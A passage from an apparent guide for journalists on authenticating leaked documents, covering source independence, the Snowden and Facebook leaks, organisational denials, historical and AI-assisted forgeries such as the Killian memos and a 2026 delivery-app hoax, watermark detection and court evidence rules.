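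So the argument works well against the claim that someone invented an entire archive, provided the archive refers to many real people and events and reporters have checked a good number of them. Length alone is weak evidence, because a short program can write a million lines of invented test results or training steps in seconds, and none of them need mention anything an outsider could look up.

Even for a rich archive like the Panama Papers, the argument does little to rule out a small number of false items, as in a tainted leak. A random sample would usually miss them, as it would on the Hunter Biden drive. The reporters' searches for famous names were probably more likely to find them, because a forger who wanted a scandal would have put the false items where reporters would look. But the reporters could have found a false document without recognising it as false. If the forger had taken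 a real company's folder and changed only the owner's name, the folder number, the company's registration date and the official directors would all still have matched. To catch the change, a reporter would have needed an older copy of the folder or someone who had dealt with the real owner.

Generated text has also weakened the premise that forging many documents takes a lot of work. AI can produce thousands of papers like the one in the 2026 delivery-app hoax. Mistakes don't have to multiply as documents are added, because a forger can start with a table of invented employees, projects and dates and have a model write every document from it. Names and numbering then agree automatically. The forger can also ask for occasional typing errors or misfiled attachments, which are common in real archives.

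Making forged documents agree with outside records is still hard. A model can write a convincing folder for a shell company, but it can't create a ten-year-old entry for the company in a public register or make a bank pay a fine over it. A reporter judging a very large leak should therefore give much more weight to how many details she has confirmed in records that neither a forger nor the leaker could have written than to the leak's size.

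## Confirmation by outside sources and by the organisation itself

Many internal documents cannot be checked against public records, so a reporter has to ask people who wrote or received them, or who saw the events they describe. Reporters usually contact the organisation itself last. The value of an answer depends on how the person knows it and what they gain by giving it.

### When two sources count as two

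Two sources are independent only if neither relies on the other or on the leaker. Suppose two former employees tell the reporter that 12 of the heater company's 400 heaters overheated. She has two independent sources if one watched the tests and the other received the memo by email in March. But if both read the memo last week in a group chat where the leaker had posted it, their accounts don't confirm it, because they would have said the same thing if the memo were forged.

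The employee who received the email can confirm that the memo is authentic, while the one who watched the tests can confirm that the number in it is right.

A reporter should therefore ask each source how they know, preferably before showing them the document, because people easily come to "remember" what they have just read. A source who can add a checkable detail that isn't in the document, such as who else attended the meeting, provides stronger confirmation than one who only agrees with it.

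Published reports can share a source too. On 6 June 2013 The Washington Post and the British newspaper The Guardian reported that the NSA was collecting data directly from the servers of nine internet companies, under a programme called PRISM. The two stories appeared within minutes of each other, according to *How did mainstream media get the NSA PRISM story so hopelessly wrong?* (2013), a critique published soon afterwards. Both newspapers had relied on the same set of slides from the same man, Edward Snowden, so their agreement was not independent confirmation, and neither was the repetition of the claim by many other outlets. If the slides described the programme loosely, both newspapers would make the same mistake.

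In October 2021 dozens of outlets published stories from the Facebook Papers. The Markup's *Inside The Facebook Papers* (2021) notes that all of them used documents from one whistleblower. The number of outlets was therefore not evidence in itself, though each newsroom could add evidence by finding its own witnesses.

### How Barton Gellman vetted Snowden

In early 2013 an anonymous source contacted the documentary filmmaker Laura Poitras, who asked Gellman for advice in February. They had good reason to suspect a hoax. Contently's *Journalism Is Effectively Being Criminalized* (2014) reports that when Janine Gibson, who ran The Guardian's US edition, first saw Snowden's documents, she thought they were either a huge story or "The Hitler Diaries", the forged diaries that a German magazine had bought and published in 1983.

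Gellman and Poitras tested the source before they had any documents. According to a Columbia University case study, Gellman asked questions to which he already knew about 80% of the answer. He had spent years reporting on warrantless surveillance under President George W. Bush, and he told Frontline that everything he could check was exactly right. What was new to him plausibly filled gaps in his knowledge. He still worried that someone might have mastered the public record and invented the rest.

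The abbreviation STLW was better evidence against that possibility. It stood for Stellar Wind, the code name of the Bush-era programme. Newspapers had printed the code name but not the abbreviation, so someone who had only read them was unlikely to know it. The abbreviation couldn't rule out an insider planting a false story.

Gellman recalls that Snowden also separated what he knew from what he was guessing, and sometimes answered simply, "I don't know that." A hoaxer is under more pressure to have an answer for everything, though a clever one could fake ignorance. By March 2014, Gellman said, neither he nor any official he had spoken to had been able to rebut anything Snowden had told him as fact.

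In the second half of May, Snowden gave his name, his Social Security number, his government identity number and details of the cover he had used at the CIA. Reporters would normally look up such details at once, but Gellman and Poitras held back because they feared the NSA was already watching for searches on his name. Gellman looked him up only shortly before the first story. He had imagined a much older man, so when the date of birth showed that Snowden was 29, he at first took it for a typing error.

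Snowden also asked the Post to publish a cryptographic key that would let him prove to a foreign embassy that he was the source, Gellman recounts in an article reproduced by The Pulitzer Prizes. The newspaper made no promise. Such a proof would have shown who leaked the slides but not who wrote them.

Once Gellman had documents, he could not show them to his contacts, because officials with security clearances were supposed to report anyone they knew to have classified material. He therefore discussed the subjects in general terms. He asked the people he trusted most whether they would want to know if a reporter had information he wasn't supposed to have. Some said yes, and others said they would want him out of the house. The general conversations were useful because his contacts had not seen the documents, so if they described a programme as the documents did, they were not repeating what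 they had just read.

The best confirmation came when Gellman gave an official only a document's title, author and date, and the official fetched his own copy and acknowledged that the document was authentic. The official did not rely on Snowden or on Gellman's copy, and the government did not want the document published. Gellman also avoided the risk that The Intercept took when it showed the government a copy of Reality Winner's report.

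Matching a document's title, author and date doesn't show that the reporter's copy is unaltered. If someone had changed a figure before the file reached Gellman, the official would still have found the title in the NSA's records and given the same answer. To detect such a change, a reporter also has to check the passages she plans to publish against the organisation's copy, for instance by reading them out over the phone.

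*How 160,000 intercepted communications led to our latest NSA story* (Gellman, 2014) describes a later Post story that drew on 22,000 files from Snowden, which contained about 160,000 intercepted conversations. Researchers traced many account holders through court filings, voter rolls and other records. To protect privacy, the Post decided to quote conversations only with the speaker's consent, and an Australian woman agreed to let it quote hers. Her agreement also helped to authenticate the conversation, because she knew what she had written and had no connection with Snowden.

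### The dispute over PRISM

The PRISM slides were real. On the night the first stories appeared, James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, defended the programme as legal and condemned its disclosure. He also said the reports contained numerous inaccuracies but did not name any.

The dispute was about one line on a slide, "Collection directly from the servers of these U.S. Service Providers", followed by the companies' names. The Post's first version stated as fact that the NSA and the FBI were tapping directly into the companies' central servers. The Guardian wrote that the NSA could "directly and unilaterally seize" communications from them.

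After the PRISM slides leaked, Apple's spokesman said the company had "never heard of PRISM", and Facebook's chief security officer denied giving any government organisation direct access to its servers. Neither statement conflicts with the slides being authentic. PRISM was the NSA's own name for the programme, so a company could supply data without having heard the name, and a denial of "direct access" doesn't exclude other ways of handing data over.

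*How did mainstream media get the NSA PRISM story so hopelessly wrong?* blames both newspapers for not asking an independent technical expert to vet the claim. It concludes that PRISM was probably an automated way of processing legal requests. Google said it normally delivered data by secure file transfer or in person. The critique also notes that the Post rewrote its story the next day without telling readers what had changed. The new version dropped the statement that the companies participated "knowingly" and instead called their cooperation "essential".

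Glenn Greenwald, who wrote The Guardian's story, replied that the slides clearly claimed direct collection, that the companies denied it, and that he had reported both because the discrepancy was the story. That is a fair defence of publishing the slide, but not of the sentence about seizing data unilaterally, because he had not presented that claim as disputed.

The Post's later reporting offered a way to reconcile the two sides. A classified report by the NSA's inspector general described staff sending instructions to "equipment installed at company-controlled locations", rather than to the companies' servers. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the slide was technically inaccurate but matched the experience of analysts, who typed in a request and received the results without dealing with anyone at the company.

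Two days after the first stories, Clapper's office described PRISM as an internal government computer system for handling data that companies supplied under court supervision. It denied that the government took data from the companies' servers unilaterally. In July 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog with access to classified material, gave a similar account, in which the government sent a company a selector, such as an email address, and the company had to hand over the messages sent to or from it.

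The critics were therefore largely right about the mechanism. The Post's account of the legal controls was better supported. Gellman explains that the court approved broad classes of foreign target and never learned which individuals the NSA had selected. President Obama suggested in his first public response that the government needed an individual warrant to read someone's mail. Gellman told Frontline that this was untrue, so a reporter shouldn't assume that an official's correction is accurate either.

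The official who checked his own copy could confirm whether a document was authentic, but he could not have clarified an imprecise sentence in it. The inspector general's report was more useful for that than a second newspaper, because someone else at the NSA had written it for a different purpose.

### The Facebook Files

In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal began publishing the Facebook Files, a series about harms that Facebook knew its products caused. Harvard Magazine (2024) reports that the series drew on more than 20,000 documents, most of them from Frances Haugen, a product manager at the company. She first met Jeff Horwitz, the series' lead reporter, on a hiking trail in Oakland in December 2020, according to Deccan Herald's *Inside the big Facebook leak*.

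Haugen found the documents on Workplace, a version of Facebook that its employees used for work. Her legal team said she photographed her screen with a phone because downloading files or taking screenshots was more likely to arouse suspicion (Business Report, *This is how Facebook whistle-blower Frances Haugen took documents from Facebook*). A forensic laboratory could have learned little from such photographs.

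The Journal instead had good evidence of provenance. *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect* (Hendrix, 2022) transcribes a public conversation between the two. Haugen had moved to Puerto Rico, and about a month before she left Facebook she learned that its rules did not let her work from there. Horwitz joined her while she still had access to the company's systems. He asked questions to help her see what mattered to the public, but he says he never asked her to take a particular document. She left in May, and the Journal published its first story four months later.

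Horwitz also recalls telling former employees by phone that the Journal had already seen their work, which made people who had signed confidentiality agreements more willing to talk. A researcher who can explain how she wrote a report is an excellent witness to its authenticity, and her account doesn't depend on Haugen. More former employees spoke up after publication. On Fresh Air's *What Leaked Internal Documents Reveal About The Damage Facebook Has Caused*, Horwitz said that he knew some of their names from the documents and that they called the reporting broadly correct. They had read the articles by then, but they were also describing their own work.

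Haugen's side gave at least some of the documents to Congress and to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US listed companies. The encyclopedia article *2021 Facebook leak* counts eight complaints to the SEC. Knowingly giving false documents to a federal agency is a crime, so a forger would have taken a much greater risk by filing them. Filing alone doesn't authenticate a document, though, because the regulator accepts what arrives and checks it later, if at all. Congress and the SEC could demand Facebook's own copies for comparison.

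Facebook did not dispute the documents' authenticity in its main published replies. The Wall Street Journal's (2021) article on Instagram, which a House committee reproduced, quoted an executive as saying he was "very proud of this research". A few days later, in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), the company's head of global affairs, accused the newspaper of "deliberate mischaracterizations" and of cherry-picking quotes from "leaked material", but not of printing anything forged. Raychoudhury (2021), the head of research, answered the Instagram article in detail in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* and also treated the slides as genuine.

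On 29 September Facebook gave Congress the two full slide presentations behind that story and published them with comments. The Journal had warned that it would publish them itself, according to Input's *Facebook publishes heavily annotated research on Instagram's toxicity*. Every slide in Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1* is labelled "Original research", and according to a note on the first, employees shared the report internally in November 2019. Facebook thus directly confirmed that the two presentations were authentic, but the leak contained more than 20,000 documents.

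The argument was about accuracy and completeness. One slide had the headline "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". Raychoudhury objected that the figure applied only to girls who had already reported a problem with body image. Of those girls, 22% said Instagram made it better, 45.5% said it made no difference, and the remaining 32.5% said it made things worse. On the other 11 issues on the slide, more affected girls said Instagram helped than said it harmed. The Journal had described the slide as a summary of research on "teen girls who experience the issues", though a reader could easily miss the qualification.

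In its notes, Facebook also criticises its own researchers. Fewer than 150 teenage girls in six countries had answered the questions about body image, so the "one in three" figure represented fewer than 50 girls. One slide gave the number of "hard life moments" in the survey as 23 when it was 22, and on another slide the graph did not support the subtitle. By the company's own account, the presentation was authentic but partly inaccurate.

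Facebook doesn't seem to have called any of the leaked documents it never published a forgery, and this is the best evidence from the company that they are authentic. It could have checked them by comparing the pages Haugen had opened with what the Journal printed. Horwitz describes its systems as very precise in recording what employees did, and Haugen's lawyers expected the company to identify her from those records once reporters asked for comment. Facebook also had a reason to check, because one proven forgery would have damaged the whole series. This argument is strong for the documents that the Journal quoted prominently, but weak for the thousands that Facebook had no particular reason to examine.

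### Reading an organisation's reply

An organisation is usually independent of the leaker but almost never neutral. The table ranks its possible replies from the strongest evidence that a document is authentic to the weakest.

| Reply | Example | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms the document | Meta, on leaked rules for its chatbots | Very probably authentic, if the organisation checked its own copy |
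| Asks the reporter to withhold particular details | The NSA and the CIA, on two surveillance targets | Those details are very probably real |
| Demands the data back | Tesla, on the files that Handelsblatt received | Some real data has probably leaked |
| Objects to the context | Facebook, on its Instagram research | Probably authentic, if the organisation has seen the document |
| Stays silent or refuses to confirm | The NSA, on a report used in court | Almost nothing |
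| Calls the document a forgery | China's foreign ministry, on the Xinjiang Police Files | Possibly forged, depending on what a lie would cost |

In the 160,000 conversations, Gellman's team found four surveillance targets who were already in custody. The team took their names to the NSA and the CIA, and officials asked it to withhold two of them, explaining off the record why naming those men would derail operations that were still under way. The Post left those two out and named the others, a Pakistan-based bomb builder and a suspect in a 2002 bombing on Bali. If a forger had invented the two men, officials would have had no operations to protect. A vague claim that a story would harm security is much weaker evidence of authenticity, because an official could make it without looking at the document.

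Lawyers sometimes demand the return of "any confidential material" before they know what a newspaper has. A legal demand is stronger evidence that leaked files are genuine if the lawyer identifies them or the person who took them, as Tesla's lawyer did.

An organisation's complaint that a leaked document was taken out of context is good evidence that the document is authentic only if the organisation knows exactly what it is objecting to. Raychoudhury discussed percentages on a particular slide, which she could hardly have done without having it. A spokesman who has heard only a one-sentence summary of a story does not confirm the document by saying that the story "lacks context".

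Silence is hard to interpret because many organisations have a policy of not discussing leaks. In a lawsuit over surveillance, the NSA refused to authenticate a leaked draft of a 2009 inspector general's report on Stellar Wind. EFF, the digital rights group behind the case, then filed a declaration in which Snowden confirmed that it was the document he had found at work. The declaration is first-hand evidence of where the document came from, but it isn't independent corroboration, because Snowden was the leaker.

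Denials need the closest reading because they may address whether a claim is accurate without addressing whether the document is authentic. In 2026 DoorDash denied that an accusation described how it operated, and in 2013 the internet companies denied "direct access" without discussing the slides. A reporter can avoid some of this ambiguity by asking separately whether the organisation produced the document, whether the passages match its own copy, and whether they are true. If the company answers only the last question, she should ask the other two again.

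Even a specific denial can be wrong. Facebook's Oversight Board, which the company set up to review its content decisions, asked for data about XCheck, a programme that shielded prominent users from the normal rules. Horwitz told Fresh Air that Facebook replied that the data did not exist, although the leaked documents included dashboards of such data. The person who drafted the reply may not have known about the dashboards, since a spokesman in a large company can sincerely deny a document that another department wrote.

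### When a false reply pays

An organisation gains from a false denial if people are likely to believe it and unlikely to find out. Suppose that the genuine memo would cost the heater company £10 million in lost sales, and that a successful denial would save all of it. If someone later proved the memo real, the lie would cost a further £40 million. Writing *p* for the chance of exposure, the denial pays on average if

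(1 − *p*) × 10 > *p* × 40

which is true only when *p* is below 20%. These sums are invented, but the comparison explains why the same denial can mean different things. If the company knows that the reporter has a signed email, or that a supplier holds a second copy, lying is foolish and a firm denial deserves serious attention. If it believes that she has only a typed transcript, lying is much safer and the denial is weaker evidence of forgery. A reporter can make a denial more informative by telling the company how strong her evidence is, but doing so may also help it to find the source.

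Other circumstances make a false denial less risky. A government that keeps reporters out of a region has little reason to fear that they will disprove its denial, which is one reason to discount China's dismissal of the Xinjiang files. A company days away from a share sale, or a candidate days away from an election, may only care that the denial holds until then. An unsigned file that few people have seen, such as an AI company's cluster configuration, is also fairly safe to deny. Facebook, by contrast, knew in September 2021 that the Journal had many more documents and could publish any of them, so a false claim of forgery would probably not have lasted a week. If the documents had been forged, Facebook could have safely said so, which makes its failure to claim forgery stronger evidence that they were genuine.

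False confirmations are probably rarer, because most leaks embarrass the organisation they come from. But an organisation can gain from confirming a forgery that flatters it. An AI company looking for investors could benefit from a forged training log that shows its next model far ahead of its rivals, and it might confirm the log or even plant it. An organisation might also confirm a mildly damaging forgery to draw attention away from more damaging facts.

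Careless confirmation is a more ordinary danger. A press officer may recognise a document's title and confirm it without opening the file, or confirm a whole collection after seeing a few pages. Ramón Fonseca's blanket statement that the Panama Papers were authentic would have covered any forged contract added to them.

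## Forged and altered leaks, and how they were caught

On 8 September 2004, less than two months before the US presidential election, the television network CBS broadcast a report based on four memos about George W. Bush's service in the Texas Air National Guard. The memos were almost certainly forgeries, but like most forgeries that reach the public, they had passed several checks first. The White House had received copies before the broadcast and hadn't disputed them, which CBS's producers counted as support.

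### The Killian memos

The memos were dated 1972 and 1973 and bore the name of Jerry Killian, Bush's squadron commander, who had died in 1984. In one, the writer complains of pressure to give Bush a better evaluation than he deserved.

An examiner working for CBS compared the signatures with genuine ones and thought they matched. But he had only copies, and anyone can paste a real signature onto a new page and photocopy it. The contents were consistent with Guard records that were already public, but a forger could have read those too. A producer read the text over the phone to Killian's former superior, General Bobby Hodges, and believed he had confirmed it. When Hodges later saw the pages, he called them fake. Reading a document aloud is a good test if the listener has a copy to compare it with, but Hodges had only his memory of Killian's opinions from thirty years earlier.

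Within hours of the broadcast, readers on a conservative web forum questioned the memos' typography. Most office typewriters of the period gave every letter the same width, but in the memos an "i" took up less room than an "m", and the "th" after some numbers was small and raised. A few expensive machines of the early 1970s could produce these features, so neither proved the memos were forged. The blogger Charles Johnson then typed one of the memos into Microsoft Word at its default settings. His version matched the memo almost exactly, and every line ended at the same word. Typists in 1973 chose where to end each line, so a genuine memo would be very unlikely to match Word's line breaks throughout.

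CBS's source, a former Guard officer named Bill Burkett, first said that he got the memos from another Guardsman, then admitted that this was untrue. He also said that he had burned the originals after faxing copies, so nobody could test the ink or paper. On 20 September, twelve days after the broadcast, CBS conceded that it could not prove the memos were authentic.

CBS appointed Dick Thornburgh, a former US attorney general, and Louis Boccardi, a former head of the Associated Press, to investigate. *For the Record*, part of an online archive about the programme's presenter, Dan Rather, summarises their January 2005 report. They found that CBS had rushed to air allegations it had not adequately verified and was slow to respond to criticism. They did not conclude that the memos were forgeries, though a typewriter expert they consulted thought the memos were made on a computer. The lawyer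 James Goodale challenged the report in the New York Review of Books, and Thornburgh and Boccardi answered him there.

The panel's caution is defensible, because an examiner who has only blurred copies can rarely be certain. But it doesn't justify the broadcast, since CBS was responsible for showing that the memos were real. Killian's former secretary, Marian Carr Knox, said that she had not typed the memos and thought they were fake, but that they reflected what Killian believed. If she was right, they resemble the heater memo that the engineer typed herself.

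### Altered files from the Open Society Foundations and David Satter

Critics of the Killian memos could challenge everything on the page, but an altered document contains much less for them to challenge. The two cases of alteration that Citizen Lab reconstructed took far longer to expose.

In November 2015 the hacktivist group CyberBerkut posted files stolen from the Open Society Foundations. Someone had added the anti-corruption foundation of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny to a budget, a funding strategy and a note about Russia's law on non-governmental organisations, so that he appeared to depend on foreign money. The forger had put a dollar amount in a date column and left "an" in front of "news sites" in the strategy, having made the noun plural and forgotten to remove the article. But real budgets and strategies contain similar mistakes, and a reader with no reason for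 suspicion would have overlooked these.

The changes came to light because a site called DC Leaks later published files from the same theft without the additions. In August 2016, nine months after CyberBerkut's release, the magazine Foreign Policy compared the two sets. Citizen Lab, which gets some of its funding from the Open Society Foundations, then obtained the originals from the foundations' staff, confirmed the magazine's findings and found more alterations. If only the altered versions had been published, the case for tampering would have depended on the foundations' own account.

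The forger who altered David Satter's report a year later was more thorough. Hackers got into his account on 7 October 2016, and CyberBerkut published the doctored report on 22 October. In those 15 days the forger added ten articles, extended the project's dates to cover them, raised the stated number of publications to match, and cut a note about a translator that would have contradicted the new story. RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, cited the document as proof of more than 20 reports meant to discredit President Putin and his circle. Citizen Lab published its comparison with Satter's original on 25 May 2017, seven months after the leak.

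A reporter could have tested one of the additions without the original. The doctored report said that the newspaper Vedomosti would publish an article by the journalist Elena Vinogradova on 24 or 25 October, two or three days after the leak. Citizen Lab found no concrete evidence that any such article appeared. A reporter who waited until the 26th would have had a reason for doubt, but only a slight one, because newspapers often drop planned articles. Citizen Lab also considers the possibility that the forger knew of a real, unpublished story through surveillance. In that case, Vinogradova could have confirmed the story, and a reporter following the usual reasoning about unpublished details would have wrongly taken her confirmation as strong evidence that the report was genuine.

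Most of the people accused in both leaks were not the people whose files the hackers had stolen. Navalny could deny receiving any such money, but he had no original document to produce. Only Satter and the foundations had the originals, and Citizen Lab notes that a theft victim may be unwilling or even forbidden to publish the real document. Companies would face the same problem. If a forger altered a leaked heater-company memo to blame a supplier for the faulty parts, the supplier would have to ask the heater company to release a confidential file to clear the supplier's name.

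### The Macron leak

Emmanuel Macron's campaign had prepared for forgery and responded to the leak within hours. Jeangène Vilmer (2019), in *The "Macron Leaks" Operation*, divides the affair into a disinformation campaign, a hack and a leak. A few days before the leak, a story about secret foreign bank accounts circulated with forged documents to support it, but was quickly debunked. The leak came on Friday 5 May 2017, two days before the final round of the French presidential election. Jeangène Vilmer puts it at 15 gigabytes of stolen data, including 21,075 emails. The files began to circulate at about seven in the evening, according to Lawfare's *The Macron Leaks*, and French law required the campaign to stop making public statements at midnight.

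Most of the material seems to have been real. When WikiLeaks put a searchable archive of 71,848 of the campaign's emails online that July, it reported valid DKIM signatures on 21,075 of them, or 29%. Forgeries are usually more believable when mixed with real emails, but Berlin Policy Journal describes these as so absurd that they threatened to discredit everything else.

The other evidence of tampering was the Russian-language Excel metadata in some of the files. The security researcher Matt Suiche pointed it out the following day in a post that IBTimes UK's *'Guilt by volume'* (2017) reproduces. The added labels were the Russian words for "author" and "print area". According to ECFR's *The Macron leak that wasn’t*, Suiche thought it impossible to tell whether someone had left them by mistake or on purpose. Saving a spreadsheet in a Russian edition of Excel adds such labels without changing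 any figures, so they could not be used to identify which documents had false contents.

Macron's campaign said at once that the leak contained fakes, but it had a motive to say so whether or not it was true. According to CSIS's *The Macron Leaks*, the campaign's head of digital operations, Mounir Mahjoubi, then boasted that the campaign had forged some documents itself and planted false information in others to confuse intruders. The electoral commission asked the press not to report on the leak before the vote, and most French outlets complied.

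Planting decoys worked as a defence, but it makes leaked documents much harder to authenticate afterwards. A decoy that campaign staff wrote and emailed from their own accounts would be authentic and could carry a valid signature, even though everything in it was invented. An organisation that says it has planted decoys can also disown any embarrassing document as one of them. To check that claim, a reporter would need a list of the decoys from before the leak, or at least the list's hash.

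### The delivery-app hoax

All of these forgers relied on real files or a real man's signature, but the hoaxer whom Casey Newton contacted in January 2026 worked without either, using AI tools and exploiting the public mood.

On 2 January a new Reddit account, Trowaway_whistleblow, posted a 586-word confession by someone who claimed to be a software engineer about to quit a large food delivery company. Apart from the "desperation score", the post accused the company of slowing down ordinary orders to make paid priority delivery look faster, and of charging a "regulatory response fee" to fund lobbying against drivers' unions. Axios reports that the post collected about 86,000 upvotes and that a screenshot had more than 36 million views on X. The accusations seemed believable because delivery companies have a record of mistreating drivers. Jones (2026), in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges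 in detecting fact from fiction*, notes that some news outlets lent them credibility before anyone had checked them.

Newton writes in Platformer that the owner of the account behind the hoax answered his first message within nine minutes. The owner offered a picture of an employee badge that read "Uber Eats", with the name blurred. The next morning he sent the paper, titled "AllocNet-T: High-Dimensional Temporal Supply State Modeling". It was dated 14 October 2024 and credited to Uber's "Marketplace Dynamics Group, Behavioral Economics Division". He said other reporters had it too and asked when Newton would publish.

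The paper passed the first check because it looked like other papers of its kind. Newton has covered technology companies for years and had read many AI papers, but he says he may have only half understood them. He lacked the technical knowledge to see that this one was nonsense. He also admits to wishful thinking, because this was the sort of story his newsletter exists to publish.

In hindsight the paper fitted the post too well. It described the scoring system and also supported the post's other accusations. One section covered "Greyballing" to evade regulators, a subject that does not belong in a paper on system architecture. Greyball was a real Uber tool for hiding from officials, but the press had exposed it years before, so mentioning it was not evidence that the paper was authentic. The last pages proposed using data from drivers' Apple Watches to find those in distress, and listening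 through their phones for crying or arguments. A real company might conceivably consider one of these ideas, but it is much less likely to have put them all in a single document that an unhappy engineer could download.

Newton first became suspicious when the source couldn't name a colleague, and only then did he run the badge through Gemini. The source broke off contact roughly a day after their first exchange. The former ridesharing engineer read the paper after that and confirmed what Newton already suspected. A smaller sign was that the Reddit post was in fluent English while the messages were full of spelling mistakes, though a nervous engineer might use AI to polish a post and disguise his style. The post was also inconsistent. According to TBPN Digest's *Casey Newton debunks viral Reddit hoax accusing Uber and DoorDash* (2026), a summary of an interview with Newton, the poster claimed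 that the priority fee did nothing but also that the company delayed everyone else's orders, which would mean the fee did buy a faster delivery.

At least two other newsrooms dealt with the same man. Pixel Envy's *A Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an A.I. Scam* quotes a reporter at the newsletter Hard Reset, who exchanged messages with him and concluded that he was sending the document around hoping somebody would publish it. If two of these newsrooms had published, their stories would have looked like separate confirmation, as the first PRISM stories did.

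TBPN Digest reports that an NBC News reporter later told Newton the hoaxer had made the Uber Eats badge by having an AI tool alter her own NBC badge, apparently from a picture she had sent him. This explains why the badge looked plausible. It also means that a reporter who shows identification to an anonymous source may be giving the source a template for a fake. But former Uber employees said the company has no separate Uber Eats badge. Engadget's *Viral Reddit post critical of food delivery apps may have been AI-generated* (2026) also remarks on the wording.

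The Uber case is the closest known precedent for a forged record from an AI company. The paper purported to come from an internal research group and to describe a machine-learning system, with formulas and diagrams that few reporters could judge. It was unsigned, and there was no undisputed paper from the same group to compare it with. A forged training log would have been harder for Newton to judge, since he had at least seen AI papers before, and hardly anyone outside the laboratories has seen many logs. A log would also have been less likely to contain the lurid passages that made the Uber paper ridiculous on a second reading.

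### Watermarks and text detectors

Gemini exposed the badge as a fake by detecting SynthID, a watermark in the image's pixels that people can't see but Google's software can. The watermark was there only because the hoaxer had used a Google tool. If he had used an image generator that adds no watermark, such as an open one running on his own computer, this check would have found nothing.

Newton had some luck, because the SynthID detector then caught only images from Google's tools. It now also catches at least some images from OpenAI's, so a forger has to be a little more careful to avoid detection. In November 2026 a picture of a supposed US government memo about Apple devices spread online. Lead Stories' *FAKE AI-Generated Image Shows Homeland Security Investigations Memo On Apple iOS 27 Update* (2026) reports that the detector identified it as "made or edited with OpenAI".

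Finding a watermark is much stronger evidence of forgery than finding none is of authenticity. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of badge forgers use a tool that leaves a watermark, and that 2% of genuine badge photos have one because the owner used AI to blur his name. A watermark then has a likelihood ratio (genuine to forged) of 0.02 ÷ 0.6, or 1 to 30, which is strong evidence of forgery. The absence of a watermark has a ratio of 0.98 ÷ 0.4, or about 2.5, which is weak evidence that the badge is real. As forgers learn which tools to avoid, the second ratio will fall towards 1.

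Asking a chatbot whether a picture looks artificial is much less reliable than checking it for a watermark. The Verge corrected *That viral Reddit post about food delivery apps was an AI scam* (2026) because the first version cited Gemini's written opinion of the badge as evidence instead of the watermark check.

AI-generated text is harder to identify. The Verge ran the Reddit post through eight tools. Copyleaks, GPTZero, Pangram, Gemini and Claude rated it likely to be AI-generated, ZeroGPT and QuillBot rated it human, and ChatGPT's answer was inconclusive. If AI did write the post, as seems very likely, a reporter who used only ZeroGPT or only QuillBot would have got the wrong result.

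Practised readers can do better. In a 2025 experiment, the computer scientists Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer asked people to judge whether each of 300 English articles was written by a human or by AI. Five people who often used AI for their own writing misjudged only one article by majority vote. But the models that wrote the AI articles are now about two years old, and an article has far more style to judge than a log or a table of settings.

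Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not settle whether a leaked document is genuine, because employees also use AI to draft real ones. If AI wrote 60% of a company's real internal papers and 90% of the forged ones, a correct finding of "AI-written" would have a likelihood ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or 0.67. Odds of 1 to 4 that a paper is genuine would fall only to 1 to 6. At a company where staff write nearly everything with AI, the finding would barely help distinguish real papers from forgeries.

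### What exposed them, and the forgeries nobody found

| Case | What the forgery passed | What exposed it | Time from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killian memos | Signature comparison, fit with public records | Typography, then the source's changed story | 12 days |
| Open Society files | Genuine surroundings | A second copy from the same theft | 9 months |
| Satter report | Internal totals, existence of the added articles | The author's original | 7 months |
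| Macron leak | Genuine surroundings | The campaign's statement, absurd contents, metadata | Hours to a day |
| Delivery-app hoax | Resemblance to real AI papers and a real badge | No colleagues, watermark, a former engineer | About 4 days |

Examining the document exposed forgers who had been careless. Whoever made the Killian memos could have found an old typewriter, and the delivery-app hoaxer could have chosen another image generator. It would have been much harder to supply a colleague who remembered the AllocNet-T project, or to stop Satter from keeping his own copy. Checking with colleagues or against a victim's copy relies on someone's identity, access or experience, which a forger can't get from better software. An accomplice could still pose as the colleague, so reporters need to find such people independently of the source.

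Both slow cases were alterations of real documents. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but the difference makes sense. A wholly invented document can look wrong to anyone with relevant knowledge, while a good alteration may look wrong only to the few people who know the original, and they may be too busy to check it. AI may also slow the detection of forgeries that would otherwise be caught quickly. Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-writes a newsletter on digital deception, told Newton that fabricators can now take up reporters' time with evidence convincing enough to need checking, on a scale that was impossible before.

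All five cases were also solved, and solved cases can make the usual checks look more reliable than they are. Suppose that forgers make 100 false leaks, 40 carelessly and 60 with care, and that reporters expose 95% of the careless ones and 20% of the careful ones. Anyone who studies the exposed forgeries will see 38 careless ones and 12 careful ones, and will conclude that about three quarters of forgeries are careless, when the true share is 40%. The other 50 forgeries, 48 of them careful, will have been published as genuine or dropped for lack of proof.

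## How courts and official investigators authenticate documents

A reporter who doubts a leaked memo can only ask the company for the original, while a court can order the company to hand it over and punish people who destroy it or lie about it. Official investigators often have similar powers, so they can resolve cases a newsroom would have to drop. But a document can reach an American jury on much weaker evidence of authenticity than a careful newspaper would want before publishing it.

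### What investigators can compel

Suppose a customer whose heater caught fire sues the invented heater company, and his lawyer has a leaked copy of the memo. She can demand the company's own copy, earlier drafts, the email the memo was attached to, the test records behind it, the mail server's log and the backups from March. The company would have to hand these over, whereas David Satter gave Citizen Lab his original voluntarily. The lawyer can also order the supplier to produce its copy. Someone who changed 12 to 21 in the leaked version is very unlikely to have changed all of these records as well.

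The lawyer can also question the head of safety under oath. In the earlier example, a false denial that saved £10 million paid off if the chance of exposure was below 20%. If the penalties for lying to a court raise the further cost of exposure from £40 million to £190 million, the lie pays off only if that chance is below 5% (10 ÷ 200). Exposure is also more likely when the other side can get the backups.

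These powers only apply to records that still exist, and a company can usually withhold its lawyers' advice. The Canadian inquiry that found gaps in the military's message logs had official powers too, but it still couldn't tell whether anyone had tampered with the logs.

### Getting a document in front of a jury

In US federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side offering a document to produce enough evidence to support a finding that it is what that side claims. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find that the document is probably genuine, so she may have to let the jury see a memo that she thinks is fake. The other side can then call witnesses to say that the document is a forgery, and the jury decides whether it is genuine.

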